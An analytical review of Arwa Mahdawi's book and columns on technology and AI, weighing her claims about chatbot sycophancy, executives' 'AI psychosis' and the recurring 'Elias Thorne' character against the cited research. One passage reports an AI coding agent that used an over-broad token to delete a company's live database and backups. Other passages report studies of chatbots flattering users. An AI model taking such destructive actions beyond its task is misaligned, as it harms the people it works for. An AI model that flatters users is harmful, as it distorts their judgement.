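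Goodreads readers gave *Strong Female Lead* an average of 4.13 out of 5 across 449 ratings. Some had received free advance copies, though the harsher reviews suggest that the site's reviews are not just publicity. Most readers found the book quick and funny. Alexandra Davies, a gender studies student who gave it four stars, complained that Mahdawi often writes that a lot of research has proved something without citing any. She also found many typos, endnotes that didn't match the text, and a reference that looked like a reminder to find the source later. These faults are more than cosmetic because Mahdawi argues in the book for putting competence ahead of confidence.

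A reader called Laura admired the book but asked why it leaves out Marine Le Pen and Giorgia Meloni, leaders of the French and Italian far right, and Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016. Mahdawi could answer that she is recommending certain habits, which not every woman has. Even so, a chapter on women who won power without those habits would have tested her argument better than another on Ardern.

Alastair found the first half persuasive but thought the second lost focus. He found the praise of authenticity, with the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as the model, too vague to act on, because a leader also needs to know where she is leading people. He was also puzzled by the long attacks on Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk. He wrote in 2023 that few people outside Musk's own social network regarded him as a great leader. He may have underestimated Musk's following, since three years later Mahdawi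 was still arguing with commentators who thought Musk had earned his trillion dollars.

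## How technology and AI became regular subjects

Mahdawi attacked Musk and Bezos in her book as examples of bad leadership. Six months after it came out, she began writing about technology companies' products, first for advertisers. *Marketing in the metaverse*, a WFA column of 6 June 2022, is about the immersive, three-dimensional successor to the internet that Meta, the owner of Facebook, was then promoting. Mahdawi wrote that people found the metaverse hard to define "because it doesn't exist". All that existed was a handful of virtual-reality games, such as Meta's Horizon Worlds, where users were already harassing each other.

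A researcher from SumOfUs, a non-profit that campaigns against corporate power, had reported that three or four male-looking avatars sexually assaulted her avatar within sixty seconds. Some people dismissed such attacks as unreal. Mahdawi answered that the metaverse is supposed to feel real, and that a user's controllers vibrate when somebody touches their avatar. She also warned her WFA readers that a brand would look bad if guests assaulted each other at its virtual party.

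She also cited a Morning Consult survey of more than 4,000 American adults, in which 46 percent of men and 28 percent of women were interested in the metaverse. The gap did not surprise her, since privileged men are better insulated from online harassment, but the figures she gave don't include people's reasons. She advised listening to a wider range of people, avoiding gimmicks and remembering that Meta depends on advertising. She wrote that brands could make demands of the technology companies but had instead offered them "a sycophantic simpering". Four years later she made a similar complaint about chatbots and their users.

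By the following summer, advertisers had become enthusiastic about AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. In *Will AI boost DEI efforts in advertising or destroy them?* (2023), Mahdawi joked that Rent-A-Minority was now obsolete because AI let companies fake diversity without involving any humans.

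Her example was the clothing company Levi's, which had announced a partnership with Lalaland.ai, a studio that makes AI-generated fashion models. Mahdawi rather liked the idea because shoppers could see clothes on a body like their own, and photographing every garment on enough real people to do this would be very expensive. She blamed the backlash on timing and on how Levi's described the plan, which suggested that the human models would stay thin and white while AI supplied everyone else. She thought the company would have met much less anger if it had talked about customisable avatars.

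This is a brand strategist's diagnosis, and it addresses only part of the problem, since a different description would not give any work back to a model who lost a booking to an avatar. Mahdawi knew this, because in the same column she predicted that the people with the least power would lose their jobs first. She also warned of harm outside advertising, citing at least six people whom American police had arrested for crimes they didn't commit after relying on faulty facial recognition. Facial recognition is a different technology from image generation, but the arrests show what can happen when an institution adopts AI in a hurry. She admitted that she had no easy solutions and gave her readers questions to discuss, starting with who is in the room when a company plans its use of AI.

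### From advertisers to Guardian readers

In 2025 Mahdawi wrote a Guardian column about people who abstain from AI for environmental, ethical or personal reasons, and suggested that they might have a point. She did not come up with the comparison with vegans that gave these people their nickname. The Conversation's *'AI Veganism'*, an article that Georgia Tech posted in August 2025, contrasts their refusal to use AI with the usual pattern, in which sceptics take up a new technology later than everyone else.

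Some readers objected that driving a few miles to buy a burger uses far more energy than asking a chatbot a question. That weakens the environmental case for one person avoiding AI, but it doesn't affect the ethical and personal reasons, and it has little bearing on the combined demand of everyone who uses AI.

In December 2025, after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, talked about raising his child with the help of ChatGPT, Mahdawi argued in The Week in Patriarchy that such talk hides paid care work. It's a good objection, because a chatbot can tell a parent whether a rash needs a doctor, but somebody still has to look after the baby, and in rich households that person is often an employee.

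Four of the about sixteen pieces she published in June 2026 were largely about AI or discussed it at length. One, on "momfluencers" who recommend ChatGPT to lighten mothers' mental load, treated the trend as a sign of how unequally couples still divide domestic work. Another praised Pope Leo XIV for an encyclical, a formal letter to the Church, warning that AI could weaken respect for truth and so endanger democracy. The other two, one on flattery and one on a fictional lighthouse keeper, relied on research that readers can check. She published at least ten more pieces in July and August, none of them mainly about AI, so June may have been unusual.

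### Flattery and the executives

"How will AI sycophancy change us?" is the most ambitious of these columns. Mahdawi thinks sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, is distorting the judgement of ordinary people and of the powerful. She starts with a software executive's remark about his peers, then discusses a company that lost its database, "AI-theism" (the almost religious faith in AI that she sees among technology leaders), and finally human extinction.

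The executive is Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box. In a post that it-daily dates to 24 May 2026, he wrote that chief executives are "uniquely prone to AI psychosis" because they are too far from the work. They watch an AI system draft a contract but don't see the employee who must check every term and connect it to the company's earlier contracts. An executive could make that mistake even with a chatbot that doesn't flatter its users.

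Levie's remedy also suggests that flattery isn't what misled chief executives. In *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering from 'AI psychosis'*, published in Fortune, Angelo (2026) quotes him telling them to use AI "a *ton*", until they appreciate both its benefits and the work it leaves undone. This would be bad advice if flattery had misled them. The headline also stretches Levie's remark, since none of the words Angelo quotes from him mention layoffs.

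Mahdawi's next example is PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026 the company was using an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, in Cursor, a coding tool running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had a routine job in the staging environment, where developers test changes. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent used an access token with very broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The live database and its backups disappeared in about nine seconds, a figure reported in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

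In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, blamed the agent, Railway's interface and an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it". Mahdawi does not mention that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, 2026), and then tightened its rules on deletion.

The agent had more access than it needed, and no safeguard stopped it. None of these accounts involves flattery. The incident fits Mahdawi's wider view that companies trust AI too readily, but even a very sceptical boss could have lost the same data if their agent had held the same token.

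The research she cites is much stronger evidence, though it concerns other people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, tested eleven models on more than 11,000 prompts and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The other members had said yes in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful acts, which included forging a supervisor's signature. The 49 percent figure is probably a difference in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero.

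The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, about 1,600 people imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either backed them or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to a flattering version of the chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, half of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

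Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again, so a company that trains its models to please users has little reason to fix the problem. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them think less of it but did not protect them from its effects. However, the experiments measured people's judgements and intentions right after a single exchange, and did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison. Some of the models tested, such as GPT-4o, were already old when the paper appeared.

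It is reasonable for Mahdawi to suspect that chatbots affect executives as they do other users. The effect held across ages, personalities and attitudes to AI, and there is no obvious reason why a chief executive would be immune. But Cheng and colleagues studied personal quarrels, in which no outsider can settle who was right, whereas customers and accountants eventually test a business plan. Executives also had flatterers long before chatbots, as Mahdawi points out, so anyone making her case needs to show that chatbots add to the effect of human flatterers.

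She also cites a paper in The Lancet Psychiatry on chatbots and delusional thinking. Researchers are still cautious. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) describes emerging reports in which conversations with chatbots seem to amplify psychotic thinking, for instance by validating a user's grandiose or persecutory ideas. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) draws on press accounts, court documents and a published collection of cases, and treats AI-induced psychosis as a working idea rather than an established diagnosis. Cases like these can't show how common the problem is, or whether the chatbot started the illness or the person was already ill.

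Levie used "psychosis" loosely to mean over-optimism about software. When his remark appears beside research on delusions, over-optimism and delusions look like milder and more severe forms of one condition, which nobody has shown them to be.

The argument linking flattering chatbots to "AI-theism" is weaker still. Some technology leaders do hope that people will merge with machines or be replaced by them, and Mahdawi is entitled to find that alarming. But these hopes are decades older than ChatGPT, so a flattering chatbot can't have created them. It might make a believer more certain, which would be worth testing.

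### Whether executives overestimate AI

Levie's complaint can be true even if flattery isn't the cause. Angelo supports it with a 2025 survey by Rev, an AI firm, in which heavy users of AI ran into three times as many hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and spent nearly ten times as long getting answers. People who use a tool more will meet more of its errors, so the survey is weak evidence of how reliable AI is. But it suggests that an executive who tries a chatbot now and then sees fewer of the problems than the staff do.

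Some companies have also misjudged what AI costs. Uber's technology chief said the company had used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. That shows poor forecasting, but the heavy use may equally mean that the engineers found the tools worth having.

Layoffs give Mahdawi some further support. Angelo cites a Gartner study of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Among those who had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80 percent reported cutting staff, and companies made cuts whether or not the technology was paying off. Altman has also admitted that he expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by now. Yet he and other business leaders argue that companies use AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway, which would mean that some of these executives are not deluded.

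### The lighthouse keeper

Later in June the Guardian published Mahdawi's "The curious case of Elias Thorne – and what he tells us about AI inbreeding". Elias Thorne is a character who keeps appearing when people ask chatbots for a story, usually as a lighthouse keeper or a clockmaker. Mahdawi relied on 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026), in which Daniel May, a software engineer, says he found that nobody searched Google for the name until late 2025. Searches rose sharply early the next year. By then the name had spread to self-published books on Amazon, YouTube videos and fake news sites.

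The main evidence comes from *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026), a Cornell University study. The researchers asked each of four models for a story in five slightly different ways, a thousand times each, which produced 20,000 stories. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The researchers then picked out eleven words that kept recurring: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the location "lighthouse", and the occupations keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor.

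The photo caption on Mahdawi's column implies that 88.3 percent of the stories share all eleven words, but that is the share containing at least one of them. Very few can contain all eleven, because the least common of the occupations appears in only 1.9 percent of the stories. The mistake is understandable, since the wording is ambiguous both in the paper's abstract, where the eleven words occur "in 88.3% of generated stories", and in 404 Media's summary. Still, more than half of the stories contain a lighthouse, and over a quarter contain an Elias. Hamilton and Mimno counted only first names, so their figures don't cover the surname Thorne.

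They also compared how often the words occur in different kinds of writing. The last column below covers stories in the post-training data of OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's model. Post-training is when developers use examples and preferences to shape a model's answers.

| Word | AI stories (per million words) | Published novels | OLMo 3's post-training stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 52.7 |
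| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 10.1 |

The models are therefore not copying the habits of human novelists. Word frequency alone does not explain the result either, since only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the eleven words. Many of the other stories feature copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from both and towards stories like one about a quiet man in a lighthouse, but they call this speculation and leave it for later work. Mahdawi gives a similar explanation.

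She adds a second explanation, the "inbreeding" in her headline, and connects Elias with fears of model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in AI models trained on the output of other AI models. A model learns common patterns better than rare ones, so its output contains less unusual material than the human writing it learned from. If developers train the next model on that output, its own output contains even less, and after several rounds much of the unusual material is gone. In a 2024 paper that Hamilton and Mimno cite, Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that developers can avoid collapse by adding AI-generated text to the human text rather than replacing the human text.

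In the Cornell study, Hamilton and Mimno looked at finished models at one moment and found what they call *mode* collapse, in which a single model converges on a few outputs during training. The study doesn't show model collapse, because that would require following several generations of models, each learning from the last, and finding that they get worse.

The inbreeding idea still has some merit. Most of OLMo 3's post-training stories derive from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so OLMo 3 learned partly from another lab's model. But only about 3 percent of the WildChat stories contain any of the eleven words, compared with 8 to 11 percent in the smaller sets used in the later stages of post-training.

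Mahdawi's basic complaint, that AI stories are too much alike, doesn't depend on any of this. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories by human writers, using prompts from a Reddit writing forum. The AI stories were consistently more alike than the human ones, which is harder to blame on a lazy request like "write a story". Neither telling the models what to avoid nor increasing the randomness of their word choice made much difference.
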